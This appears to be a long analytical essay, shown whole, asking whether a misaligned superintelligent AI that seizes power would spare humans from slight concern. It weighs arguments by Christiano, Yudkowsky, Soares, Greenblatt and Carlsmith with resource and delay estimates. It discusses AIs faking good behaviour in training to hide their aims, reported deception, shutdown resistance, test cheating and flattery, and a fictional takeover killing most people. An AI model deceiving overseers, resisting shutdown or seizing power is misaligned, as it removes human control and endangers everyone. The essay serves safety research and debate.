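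Farm animals fare badly because people want something from their bodies. A hegemon with better machines probably wouldn't want anything comparable from humans, so wild animals are a closer parallel. People have little use for most wild animals but want their land, and they have wiped out species they liked because they wanted the habitat for something else. Defenders of the argument from security could reply that many of those people were poor or competing with their neighbours. They can't say this about factory farming, which rich and peaceful countries practise on a huge scale despite people's mild sympathy for the animals.

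Someone else asked how many of your children would have to be at risk of starving before you would kill a dog for meat. An AI that could turn any matter into descendants it cared about would always face roughly that choice, because sparing anything, including humans, would mean having fewer descendants.

Humanity's average may also be a poor guide to a single ruler, since the same species produced Gandhi and Hitler. If a tenth of people supplied all of humanity's concern for animals, the average could still be well over a millionth, but a ruler picked at random would have a 90% chance of not caring about them at all. Christiano's estimate is therefore less reassuring about a world with one mind than about a world with many.

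### Distorted aims and unrelated aims

Developers can fail in at least two ways to give an AI the aims they intended. The AI may learn a distorted version of what they wanted, such as making people look satisfied instead of helping them. Or it may acquire an aim unrelated to their wishes, realise that it is in training, and behave well so that the developers don't change that aim.

In a later discussion on LessWrong, several people suggested that this difference explains much of the dispute. Those who side with Christiano tend to expect distorted aims, which still involve people and so might include some concern for them, while those who side with Yudkowsky and Soares tend to expect unrelated aims. An AI with unrelated aims would treat people well only as a means to those aims, and would stop once it had won.

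Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of AIs with distorted aims have some concern that would favour humans, but only 1% of AIs with unrelated aims do. If the two kinds are equally common, about 20% of misaligned AIs have such a concern. If only 5% of misaligned AIs have distorted aims, about 3% of all misaligned AIs do. Two people could therefore agree about each kind of AI and still disagree sharply about misaligned AI in general, because they disagree about how common each kind is.

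In a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, written shortly before he took a job at Anthropic, Carlsmith gives reasons to expect distorted aims. Evolution could not make humans want to spread their genes as such, because for most of history they had no concept of genes. Language models learn from human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early enough for these to shape their motives. An AI can understand honesty without caring about it, but Carlsmith thinks that early understanding makes caring more likely.

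He also notes that when AIs have deceived people or resisted being shut down, they have mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task, being helpful, playing a character or perhaps surviving. He knows of no especially worrying case in which an AI went rogue to pursue a bizarre long-term goal. Yudkowsky and Soares think that flattery, cheating on coding tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" are what one would expect from alien drives. A critic replied that all of these are distinctly human, and that Hitler was a real person. This suggests distorted human aims rather than alien ones, though a recognisably human aim can still be murderous.

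Carlsmith thinks the motives of today's AIs might look very strange if anyone fully understood them, but he argues that this need not make the AIs unsafe. Image classifiers can recognise cats reliably even though they misclassify some altered pictures that would not fool a person. Similarly, an AI might care about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in training but differs from it in odd cases, and still refuse to lie whenever it mattered.

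Carlsmith is hopeful mainly about AIs that refuse to seize power, which rules out one that has already taken over. However, that AI might still have scruples that the takeover did not violate. Carlsmith points out that, on the traditional argument for AI risk, even an AI with ideal scruples would find a way to take over that respected them. Such an AI might refuse to kill people even if it didn't care about their welfare, but its scruples would protect them only from the things it refused to do.

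Carlsmith is much closer to Yudkowsky and Soares on an AI's goals for the long-term future. He accepts that if an AI does all it can to pursue goals that are not exactly right, the resulting world will be roughly valueless to humans. He makes an exception for goals that give some real weight to something exactly right.

The supplement has a similar distinction. An AI with all human values at a low weight might give humans a small but good future, while an AI with only some human values might not. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, an AI that shared every human value except the liking for novelty would make everyone repeat the same "best" day forever. The people in that example would still survive, though, which is a lower standard than having a good future.

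### Imitation and ruthlessness

*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* describes a culture clash between people who expect powerful AIs to be ruthless and people who observe that humans and language models mostly aren't. Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs modelled on the brain, is firmly in the first group. His *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, from February 2026, is a dialogue with an imaginary optimist about artificial superintelligence (ASI).

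Byrnes starts from the fact that no one founds a company or creates a new science by acting at random. An AI that can do these things must either imitate people who can, or search for actions that lead to the results it wants. He thinks language models get almost all of their ability from imitation, and that they aren't ruthless because the people they imitate aren't.

Searching for results, by contrast, is typical of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward an AI for what it achieves. Byrnes says such AIs exploit every loophole unless someone prevents it. They turn "it's good if the human is happy" into making the human's happiness as certain as possible, perhaps by forcibly drugging the person, and "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Evolution gave humans social instincts that restrain this tendency, but Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to do the same for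 AIs.

Byrnes also argues that imitation can't produce superintelligence on its own. He imagines millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years, in the hope that they will develop new sciences. Some process would have to select which new ideas to keep, or errors would pile up. He thinks only a process that aims at results could do this for so long. What the models had learned from humans would matter less over time.

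A commenter replied that human inventors pursue results too, but their social instincts usually stop them from being ruthless. An AI that started by imitating people might acquire those instincts along with the ability to invent. But the commenter thought that in practice developers would probably make a ruthless AI by accident, unless they were very skilled or very lucky. The commenter also pointed out that developers are using more and more reinforcement learning on language models, so these models may soon be less mild than those that mainly imitate people.

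Even if Byrnes is right, a ruthless AI could still care about humans. It will break any rule that stands between it and its goals, but if one of those goals, with a millionth of the total weight, is for humans to live well, it will pursue that goal ruthlessly too. So his argument is a stronger reason to distrust an AI's manners, promises and scruples than to conclude that it doesn't care about people for their own sake. It does raise the question of how an AI would acquire such a goal and in what form, since that concern can go wrong, as it does in the example of the drugged human.

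### Measuring what models value

Researchers have tried to measure how much language models value people. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and worked out from the choices how much each model valued each outcome. To compare different amounts of different things, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of units of something, such as lives saved in one country, and a and b are numbers fitted to the model's choices. Two amounts with the same U are worth the same to the model. Suppose a is 1 for two countries, but b is 2.3 higher for one of them. Since ln(10) is about 2.3, one life there is worth ten in the other.

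GPT-4o's choices ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. They also ranked GPT-4o's own wellbeing above that of many humans, including the average middle-class American. This is alarming in an AI that is supposed to serve people. But the third premise of the argument from security requires only a weak preference for humans, and a model that ranks itself above an American may still give the American far more than a billionth of its concern.

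These values depend on what a model is doing at the time. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put similar choices inside everyday tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. Changing the task shifted the rates at which models traded one outcome for another by a median factor of 2.47, much more than paraphrasing the question did. The broad order of the 50 outcomes stayed much the same. The models' choices changed most on subjective matters, including harm to people and the models' own preservation.

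A factor of 2.47 would hardly affect the argument from security, because on Greenblatt's numbers security could be decisive across a millionfold range of preferences. The more worrying possibility is that ruling the world would change a model's values far more than writing a video script does, and researchers have no way to test that.

The choices were also hypothetical. Becker measured a taste by how much someone gives up to satisfy it, and a model gives up nothing when it picks between imaginary outcomes.

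### From a well-behaved model to a ruler

Good behaviour is weak evidence that an AI cares about people if an AI that doesn't care would behave almost as well. Suppose an AI that cares behaves well in 99% of tests, and one that doesn't care, but knows that developers are watching, behaves well in 95%. Someone who thought it 50% likely that an AI cares should raise that to only about 51% after seeing it behave well in one test. Good behaviour is stronger evidence in a model too simple to pretend, but such a model is also less like an AI that could take over the world.

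Carlsmith complains that pessimists count every strange failure as evidence that AIs are hard to align, but learn nothing when AIs behave well in unfamiliar situations. The complaint is fair, but the good cases are evidence mostly about AIs that people can still correct.

An AI might really care about humans but stop after reflecting on its values. Soares imagines an AI that is nice only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. When it notices the inconsistency, it might start being nice to people it can't see too, or it might stop being nice to anyone. It might also conclude from game theory that niceness was only a crude way to get others to cooperate, and replace it with something more efficient. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect that an AI's small preference for "free people getting what they want" would not survive this sort of reflection.

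But Soares also describes a person who loves sneering at opponents, has a slight doubt about it, and eventually stops because of that doubt. He uses this example to show that a weak motive can override a strong one. If so, an AI's slight kindness might also grow when the AI thinks about it.

Another participant in the exchange with Christiano compared concern for "existing weak agents" to older generations' concern for gods in the sky. People stopped thinking in terms of those gods without feeling that they had become callous, and a superintelligence might likewise stop thinking in terms of weak agents. Christiano did not believe that humans, given enough time to reflect, would lose 99% of their kindness to existing creatures. Greenblatt thought that most humans, and most aliens, would still want to preserve anyone who wanted to go on living. Both were discussing minds that start with much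 more kindness than the argument from security requires, and it is unclear whether a millionth as much would last as well.

A takeover is good evidence that an AI does not care strongly about people, but almost no evidence about whether it cares slightly. Suppose half of all powerful AIs care strongly about people, and that this makes them a quarter as likely as the others to seize power. Then only 20% of the AIs that take over would care strongly. But an AI that gives humans a millionth of its concern would seize power almost as readily as an indifferent AI, because even the loss of all humanity would seldom be enough to stop it from trying.

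## What sparing humans costs and how strong a preference must be

A weak concern for humans saves them only if it outweighs what the AI would lose by keeping them alive, measured here as a share of its long-run resources. Estimates of that share differ by a factor of more than ten million, mainly because some count sunlight, others the area of a shell of solar collectors, and others time.

### Sunlight

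The best-known estimate, 4.5 × 10^-10, comes from *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, in which Yudkowsky compared Earth's sunlight to $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune. It is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance:

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²,

where r is Earth's radius, 6.4 million metres, and d is 150 billion metres. Yudkowsky therefore counts only the light that reaches Earth, as a share of everything the Sun gives off.

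But Earth moves. In *Welfare Biology and AI*, Drescher (2026) considered an AI that takes Mercury apart and turns it into a shell of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun. A gap open along Earth's whole orbit would take up about 4 × 10^-5 of the shell, nearly 100,000 times as much as a hole that follows Earth. The AI could use the smaller hole if its collectors had sensors and engines and moved aside whenever Earth passed, but the sensors and engines would take extra material and time to build.

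Both calculations treat the Sun as a point. A reader of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay, checked his calculation and noted that the Sun is far from a point. Its width hardly changes how much light Earth receives, but greatly increases the size of the gap needed. The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, so anyone on Earth looking through a slit as narrow as Drescher's would see less than 1% of its face. To keep Earth in full sunlight, the empty ring would have to cover about 0.7% of the shell. A second layer of collectors farther out could catch nearly all the extra light that missed Earth, so Yudkowsky's figure still holds as the least an AI could lose.

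A gap alone would not be enough, because the collectors would heat up and give off infrared. Another reader of the essay noted that Earth would by default receive about as much heat from them as light from the Sun. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that the AI would have to aim this heat elsewhere. Collectors orbiting closer to the Sun would also move faster than Earth, so it would be hard to keep the gap lined up. Drescher points out that broken collectors would drift into the gap unless the AI kept replacing them.

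All of this considers only the Sun. Another commenter on the essay pointed out that if an AI could spread through the reachable universe, it would have so many other stars that Earth's sunlight would be a share of its wealth about 10^20 times smaller. With four billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, even 0.7% of the Sun's output is only about 2 × 10^-23 of the total. Sunlight would matter much more to an AI that meant to stay in the solar system. Such an AI might also want Earth's rock and metal, which make up about half the mass of the four rocky planets.

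### Delay

An AI that hopes to own billions of galaxies has more to lose from a late start, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up and carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculated that each year of delay loses about three galaxies, or one part in five billion of everything a civilisation could ever affect. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02%, and a billion years about 20%. These percentages are nearly the same for any spacecraft travelling at 2% of the speed of light or faster, but they depend on the standard model of cosmology being right.

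At that rate, a month's delay loses an AI about 1.7 × 10^-11 of its long-run resources. Waiting five years loses it one billionth, and waiting about two days loses it one trillionth. Letting humans keep an entire star forever would lose it far less, about as much as setting out a ten-thousandth of a second late.

Sparing humans would cause a delay mainly because industry produces heat. Drescher estimates that waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would warm the planet by about 0.7°C. That is roughly 100 times humanity's present energy use, so an AI that started with today's industry would reach it in seven months if industry doubled every month, or in seven years if it doubled every year. The AI would soon have to move its growth into space, slow down, or make Earth unlivable. One participant in a discussion of Greenblatt's estimates suspected that moving into space early would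 be a serious setback, because an AI starting from the Moon and Mercury would face delays it couldn't easily avoid.

Greenblatt guessed that leaving Earth intact and growing more in space would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. Moving people into shelters would cause a shorter delay. The AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build the shelters, pause while it moved everyone inside, and then finish expanding. In Redwood Research's notes on deaths from a takeover, Greenblatt put the delay from keeping people physically alive at very likely less than a year and probably less than a month. If the AI only wanted digital copies, it would need to delay only long enough to scan people before they died.

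Christiano also guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. He added that people who expect AI to advance as fast as the pessimists Yudkowsky and Soares do should think in hours or days, since a faster industrial take-off shortens every step.

| Estimate | What it counts | Share given up | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Light that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output | None |
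| Drescher | A gap along Earth's whole orbit | 4 × 10^-5 of the shell | None |
| Christiano | All that an AI gains by killing humans | 10^-12 to 10^-9 of long-run resources | Two days to five years |
| Greenblatt, living Earth | Growing without wrecking the environment | Probably under 10^-9 of long-run resources | Under five years |
| Greenblatt, shelters | Moving people to safety | About 2 × 10^-11 of long-run resources, for a month | Probably under a month |
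| Greenblatt, digital copies | Scanning people before they die | Perhaps 10^-12 of long-run resources | Two days |

The last column and the share for shelters apply Ord's rate to the guesses about time. Matolcsi's upper limit of a hundred-millionth for a year's delay, which he used to estimate what humans might have to offer an AI, is 50 times higher than Ord's figure, but using it would not change the results much. The guesses about time are less certain than the cosmology. Nobody has modelled in any detail how much keeping Earth habitable would slow down an industry run by AIs, and Greenblatt was unsure even how the options compare. He thought keeping people's bodies alive might take anywhere from about the same resources as making digital copies to a thousand times more.

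An AI might also want to pause for its own reasons. Ord argues that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster, or success more likely, by just one part in five billion. In *The precipice* (2020), he concludes that humanity has no need to rush into space, because what matters is the relative loss, which is tiny. A patient AI that reasoned the same way could easily spend a few months testing its probes, and moving people to safety in the meantime might add no delay. An AI with a close rival could not be so patient.

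### Four agents and a price of one billionth

An AI that gives humans more than a billionth of its concern may or may not spare them, depending on what "a billionth of its concern" means. Suppose an agent has resources of 1, spends a share x on humans, and gives humans a weight w. Keeping humans alive takes one billionth of its resources. For simplicity, assume that its main aim gains in proportion to the resources spent on it, except where stated.

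Some agents would value human welfare *in proportion to spending*, but at a lower rate than their main aim. Such an agent wants to make

U = (1 − x) + wx

as large as possible. Each unit it moves to humans loses it 1 and gains it w, so it spends nothing on them whenever w is less than 1. Even a weight of 0.99 would not help. A reader of Greenblatt's notes who thinks small preferences usually have no effect gave the example of someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. This person doesn't devote 1% of their shopping to apples. They just buy peaches. The If Anyone Builds It supplement seems to have this kind of agent in mind when it asks whether a superintelligence would spare the 800 gigawatts needed to keep everyone alive. It answers that the AI would have to care about this more than about anything else it could do with the power, and notes that few people spare the sugar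 to feed the nearest anthill.

A different agent might value human survival *as a single lump*. It gets w if humans survive and nothing extra for spending more on them. If it pays, its total is

1 − 10^-9 + w,

and if it doesn't, its total is 1. It therefore pays whenever w is greater than one billionth. A weight of a millionth is a thousand times more than it needs, while a weight of a trillionth is a thousand times too small.

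With *logarithmic* preferences, each doubling of what an agent spends on something is worth the same to it, however much it already spends. It maximises

U = (1 − w) ln(1 − x) + w ln(x).

At the best value of x, the gain from moving a little more to humans equals the loss, so w / x = (1 − w) / (1 − x), which gives x = w. The agent therefore gives humans a share of its resources equal to the weight it puts on them. With a weight of a trillionth, that share might be enough for digital copies, by Greenblatt's estimate, but it would be only a thousandth of what a living Earth would require.

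Finally, an agent might use its concern *only to break ties*. It prefers a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, but it will not give up anything for that preference. Sparing humans always takes some resources, so there is never a tie, and the agent lets them die. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay drew this distinction between caring in general and caring only when all else is equal. The commenter also distinguished caring a little from caring enough. An AI might be willing to pay $1 to save someone, but once it has started taking Earth apart, air and food will cost more than that.

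| How the agent values humans | With a weight of a millionth | With a weight of a trillionth |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to spending | Spends nothing | Spends nothing |
| Survival as a single lump | Pays a billionth, and humans live | Spends nothing |
| Logarithmically | Spends a millionth, enough for a living Earth | Spends a trillionth, perhaps enough for digital copies |
| Only to break ties | Spends nothing | Spends nothing |

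Defeating its rivals makes the clearest difference to the agent that values human survival as a lump. Suppose that sparing humans during a war would lose it a fifth of everything it could hope to own, while sparing them after winning would lose it only a billionth. If it gave their survival a weight of a millionth, it would let them die during the war but spare them afterwards. The logarithmic agent would spend the same share of its resources on humans in both cases, though that share would achieve more after the war. The other two agents would spend nothing in either case. So the argument from security works only for weak preferences of a particular shape and strength.

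### Whether concern grows with wealth

An AI's weight on humans could also shrink as its prospects improve. Another reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses one point for each human it kills and can gain 1,000 points from a star. Killing all eight billion people would lose it as many points as it could gain from eight million stars. The reader thought such an AI would slow its expansion to spare humans. But it would refuse to give up a billionth of the reachable universe, which is about 400 billion stars. At Ord's rate, it would delay its expansion by a little under an hour to spare humans.

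This AI values humanity far more than the whole solar system, but only 2 × 10^-14 as much as what it could get from all the stars within reach. The reader who gave the example of peaches similarly argued that a billionth of the universe includes whole galaxies, and that an AI that wanted as much as possible would surely notice losing them.

Greenblatt replied that an agent cares slightly, in his sense, if it is willing to give up a certain *share* of its resources for something, even after it learns that it is extremely rich. He thinks an AI could easily care in this way. He agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to leave any for humans just because they were already using it. But people often don't think like that, and he suggested that even fairly committed utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

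The other reader agreed that this describes people and parliaments, where different interests each get a share, but thought it fit AIs trained by reinforcement learning poorly. The real disagreement seems to be about those AIs, and evidence about humans does little to settle it. Christiano estimates that people give more than a millionth of their resources to helping weaker creatures, but that is at today's level of wealth. Nobody knows whether the share would stay the same if humanity became 10^20 times richer.

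Language models provide a little evidence. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to models' choices, so each additional life or dollar was worth less to a model than the one before. An AI whose main aim worked like that would value its billionth galaxy much less than its first, and would have less reason to deny humans a planet. But the choices were hypothetical and the quantities were far smaller than a galaxy.

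### Impatience

Even an AI with the right kind of concern, and enough of it, might not act on it. The price of a billionth assumes that the AI is almost perfectly patient. Greenblatt's notes make an exception for an AI to which a month's delay matters much more than one part in a million, which may sound like extreme impatience. It isn't. Suppose an AI values everything r less for each year it has to wait. If sparing humans holds up its whole expansion for T years, it loses about

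r × T

of the value it expected, as long as this is small. If r is 1% a year, a month's delay loses it about 0.08%, which is more than 800 times Greenblatt's threshold. To stay below the threshold, r would have to be less than about 0.0012% a year.

An AI that discounted the future by 1% a year, and valued human survival in total at a millionth of everything else, would wait less than an hour for people to get to safety. It would not wait two days to scan them. This is because the AI dislikes getting everything else later, and Ord's lost galaxies hardly affect the result.

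Greenblatt argues that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from power that arrives years later and would be more inclined to accept a deal from humans now. This is true of a very impatient AI, but one that discounted the future at only 1% a year would still get about 90% of the value it wanted from a takeover that took ten years, so it would have little reason to abandon the attempt. Mild impatience is therefore more dangerous, because it could outweigh a weak concern for humans without doing much to discourage a takeover.

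An AI might also behave impatiently because it prefers resources near Earth to those in distant galaxies. It would then mind losing Earth's materials much more than the table suggests.

### Very small aims

An AI could also fail to act on its concern by mistake, or because it is as bad as human organisations at attending to very small aims. Greenblatt attributes the organisations' failure partly to transaction costs, the extra effort of arranging something. For example, if a company with revenue of $1 billion a year has a preference worth a millionth of that, or $1,000, a meeting to discuss it could easily cost more than that in salaries.

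The reader who gave the peaches example also suggested another way an AI might fail to act on a weak preference. Suppose an AI chooses somewhat at random, but picks options it likes better more often. If it could spare Earth with a single choice, it might occasionally do so. But protecting Earth takes many steps, and at each one the AI might do something it prefers instead. If it had a 90% chance of sticking to the plan at each step, it would complete a 50-step plan only about 0.5% of the time. This model is reasonable for an AI that is easily distracted, but less so for one that can decide once and bind itself to that decision.

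One could go further and argue that even considering humans would cost an AI more than they are worth to it. The argument is easy to test for an AI that values survival as a lump. If it has a probability p of deciding to spare humans after thinking about them, and thinking takes a share d of its resources, it should think about them when

p × (w − c) > d,

where c is the price of sparing them. Let w be a millionth, c a billionth and p just one in a thousand. The left side is then about a billionth. Even if a patient AI stopped its entire expansion for an hour to think about nothing else, it would lose only about 2 × 10^-14 of its resources, tens of thousands of times less. In practice it could set a few copies of itself to work on the question and carry on.

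The company analogy is misleading because the company's preference is worth so little in absolute terms. For the AI, a millionth of four billion galaxies is 4,000 galaxies, while the effort of thinking about eight billion people stays the same however much the AI controls. The AI would also have already thought about humans at length, since it would have had to outwit them to take over.

The continuing effort of protecting humans is a better objection than thinking time. If the AI had to check every project in every galaxy for harm to people on Earth, and the checks slowed everything down by more than a millionth, a preference worth a millionth would not be worth acting on. But only projects in or near the solar system could easily harm them, so the AI could skip the checks elsewhere. The difficulty is greatest in the first months, when nearly all of the AI's projects are on Earth and each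 must work around people.

Whether an AI has a habit of serving tiny aims may depend on how many of them it has. If an AI had a billion aims of equal weight, every one would be tiny, and ignoring them all would leave it with nothing to do. It would need some routine way of serving tiny aims, which could benefit humans. An AI with one enormous aim and a single weak concern for humans would have no such routine.

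## Whether the resources would go to living humans

An AI that cares about humans for their own sake, and sets aside enough resources to keep everyone alive, could still spend those resources on something else. Soares accepts that a trillionth of an AI's resources would give living people a decent chance of an enjoyable future if the AI satisfied their preferences "in precisely the right way". He doubts that an AI would do so, though he isn't sure his confidence is above 90%.

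An AI with pseudokindness, Soares's term for this concern for existing weak agents, would still have to decide which creatures count as agents, whether existing ones matter more than ones it could create, and which of their many wishes are their real preferences. People seldom notice these questions because they mostly deal with other people, who would give much the same answers.

### Better uses nearby

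Soares thinks that even if an AI had a preference for helping humans, there would usually be something similar that it would like better. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could raise the fish to a higher form of life in which they learned the meaning of friendship. He guesses that if humans met a young alien civilisation, they would teach it about friendship rather than grant its wishes. Because humans want to improve whoever they are being kind to, he doubts that even they spend a millionth of their resources on pseudokindness in the strict sense.

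Having more resources doesn't solve this problem. Suppose keeping an ordinary person alive takes one unit of resources and produces one unit of the happiness that an AI values, while an engineered person takes a hundredth as much and produces twice the happiness. Each unit of resources then produces 200 times as much happiness when used for engineered people. With a thousand times the resources, the AI would make a thousand times as many engineered people and still have no reason to keep existing people alive.

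Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument against people who expect an AI to keep humans for their art or curiosity. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page of their book's supplement, uses the more neutral example of an AI that loves symmetry. Even if its odd idea of symmetry ranked humans very highly, the AI could clone the most symmetrical person alive, or engineer a more symmetrical one, and pack the results into farms. Farmers did something similar to chickens for meat, and some chickens now grow breasts so large that they can't walk. People who press for better treatment of chickens care about the chickens themselves, not just about cheap eggs.

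In the scenario AI 2027, two misaligned AIs, one American and one Chinese, agree on a joint successor that has no rival. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. By 2035, datacenters and laboratories have taken over the Earth's surface. Engineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves" sit in something like offices all day, excitedly approving of whatever appears on their screens, because this satisfies some of the AI's drives. The real humans survive only as genomes and brain scans. The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence that this would happen, but it shows how a completely secure AI could want something rather like humans and spend resources on it without keeping any actual humans alive.

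A reader of Greenblatt's notes worried that an AI might also have a weak preference for remaking Earth for beauty, economic growth or obedience to the law. Greenblatt replied that it could still keep people alive while it did so. That is a good answer if the AI has separate preferences about the planet and the people on it, but not if a single preference covers both real and engineered people, because resources spent on keeping real people would then satisfy that preference less than the same resources spent on engineered ones.

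### A drifting idea of kindness

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks that even an AI that started with the right sort of concern would probably lose it on reflection. He doubts that AIs will start with such a concern, but finds it plausible in an AI with roughly human abilities and concepts. A much more capable AI might decide that "existing", "agent" and "preference" were confused ideas. He compares this to people's wish for a continuous stream of consciousness with a good past and a good future. The wish makes sense today, but its meaning would be much less clear if people could copy themselves and edit their memories.

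Habryka expects something similar to happen to him. He thinks that after enough reflection he would more likely than not stop favoring the creatures that happened to be alive in 2022 over others that could have been alive instead. He also doesn't really know what it means for a rat to want something, so he might end up being kind to an ideal rat that was not much like a real one. An AI could have the same trouble with humans. If it cared about anything human-like, he would expect it to prefer an exaggerated version. For example, he speculates that a language model's ideal human might be a mind far better than ours at producing internet text.

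In Soares's example, someone chooses something he likes better over what the fish want. The AI in Habryka's example never makes that choice and believes throughout that it is being kind, but by the end its kindness no longer applies to humans.

Christiano replied that treating existing creatures and possible ones alike is typical of utilitarians and very rare among everyone else. Habryka thought this missed his point, which was that caring about others could change in thousands of ways, of which impartiality was only one. Another participant argued that agents won't put themselves through a process if they can predict that the result will horrify them, so an AI that was even slightly kind when it began to improve itself would try to end up recognisably kind. Someone else said that kind people don't try to be as kind as possible, so a kind AI need not look for the creatures that best fit its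 idea of kindness.

These replies work better against a sudden change than a gradual one. Habryka expects each revision to feel like an improvement. If so, the AI would not predict any horror. A concern that has a millionth of the weight in an AI's decisions may also have very little influence on how the AI revises its values.

Security from rivals could make the drift more dangerous. An AI busy fighting has little time to perfect its idea of a human and few resources to build one, so a slight concern for people might lead it only to avoid harming them when this was easy. An AI without rivals could act on whatever its idea of kindness had become.

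### Free people getting what they want

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" from its training text, along with millions or billions of other preferences. They expect the others to distort this one. A LessWrong commenter compared this to someone who loves their country's culture and gains the power to rewrite every detail of it. The commenter thought this person would probably change so much that others who loved the old culture would find the new one abhorrent. An AI's other tastes could similarly alter its idea of a good human life.

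Even without any distortion, satisfying people's preferences could mean many things. An AI might grant everyone's wishes within a small budget of energy and matter, including a wish for the end of humanity. It might govern people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, even if they came to hate those values. Or it might decide that nearly all living things count as people, and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Soares asks what an AI would do if it wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences, and it isn't obvious that it would let the baby grow up.

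An AI might also pick up unpleasant ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven unless it somehow favoured the things people speak of fondly.

They offer these cases as examples, not predictions, and a long list of bad meanings doesn't show that bad meanings are likely. An AI that learned the phrase from human writing would know that nobody who talks about free people means nematodes. It might not care what people meant, but it seems more likely to acquire the usual meaning than one nobody uses. Another participant argued that the wish not to die out is so simple and deeply ingrained that almost any measure of human wishes would include it. He noted that people go to great lengths to protect endangered species while doing almost nothing about what individual animals want. That example is only partly reassuring, since an AI could preserve the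 human species with a few thousand people.

### Asking the people concerned

Christiano thinks Soares and Habryka are describing a strange way to help anyone. If humans planned a future for fish, and the fish found it as objectionable as we would find the murder of everyone, he thinks most people would drop the plan and look for another way to help. He grants that some utilitarians might go ahead if they hadn't thought about it much, but most people would ask the creatures they wanted to help, find out that they didn't want to die, and not kill them. He calls it "really misleading" to say that avoiding murder requires exactly the right form of caring and that this form is extremely rare.

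Christiano imagines a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. Its members can talk, their wishes are about as coherent as ours, and humans gain nothing by killing them. One member hopes that the humans care a tiny bit about being nice and will leave the species a trillionth of the universe. Another is certain that the humans will have strong opinions about how the species' society should look and will transform it in a way that is about as bad as murder. Christiano thinks the first is more reasonable. He says that, in practice, respecting someone's preferences usually includes respecting their independence. A helper can avoid killing others without working out what researchers call their extrapolated volition, which is what they would want if they were wiser and better informed.

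Kindness in Christiano's sense also concerns agents that already exist. An AI with this kindness wants the people now alive to get what *they* want, and nearly all of them want to go on living. The engineered people in the calculation provide 200 times as much happiness for the same resources, but creating them does nothing to give the people now alive what they want.

Asking people first also makes an AI more likely to find a way of helping that they accept. If people would accept only one in every hundred ways of helping them, an AI that chose one at random and carried it out would have a 1% chance of success. An AI that described its plans first, and dropped each one that people rejected, would reach an acceptable plan after about 100 proposals on average. The AI doesn't need to know in advance what people will accept, but it does have to respect their refusals.

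Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* gives a similar account of niceness. ("Clippy" is a nickname for an AI that wants only paperclips.) A nice agent responds directly to what others want. If aliens don't want to die, that is already a reason not to kill them, even if the agent dislikes their society. Carlsmith contrasts this with wanting matter to form a particular pattern. Existing creatures are unlikely to fit anybody's favourite pattern, so an agent that cares only about patterns will eventually use their atoms for something else, even if its pattern is delightful. Carlsmith thinks utilitarians who want as much pleasure as possible have the same problem.

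Greenblatt uses the same distinction to argue that an AI need not care only about the final arrangement of matter. He thinks that after reflection he might want to shut down existing copies of himself to free up resources, though partly because he would agree to that now. He would probably keep alive anyone who objected to dying.

Soares worried more that people would accept an AI's help than that they would reject it. Their preferences aren't very consistent, so they might approve of every step and still end up somewhere they would have refused to go at the start. If each step preserved 99% of what they had originally valued, 37% would be left after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. Soares also thought people could easily ruin themselves if they gained power before wisdom. Plenty of teenagers have foolish philosophies, and some might commit to them permanently if they could.

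One reply was that a helper with this worry could leave people alone, giving them neither power nor wisdom. Nesov's first rough definition of pseudokindness is strict non-interference, where the AI gives people and their surroundings some fixed allowance of computing power and lets them carry on by themselves. He thinks talk of satisfying preferences encourages meddling, because there is always some preference left to satisfy. He would rather the AI offer people acceptable options without manipulating them. But he admits that people left to themselves can still do something disastrous, such as building another dangerous AI.

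Humans don't always respect the wishes of existing agents either. Another reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined a planet of conscious creatures whose conventional morality requires them to build a superintelligent paperclip maker and let it turn them and their children into paperclips. They would object strongly if anyone tried to stop them. The reader predicts that many humans would demand violent intervention, and concludes that weaker beings can't rely on human respect for others. This is a fair point about independence, but the humans would intervene to keep the creatures alive, and an AI that overruled people for the same reason would not kill them.

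### Keeping people and changing them

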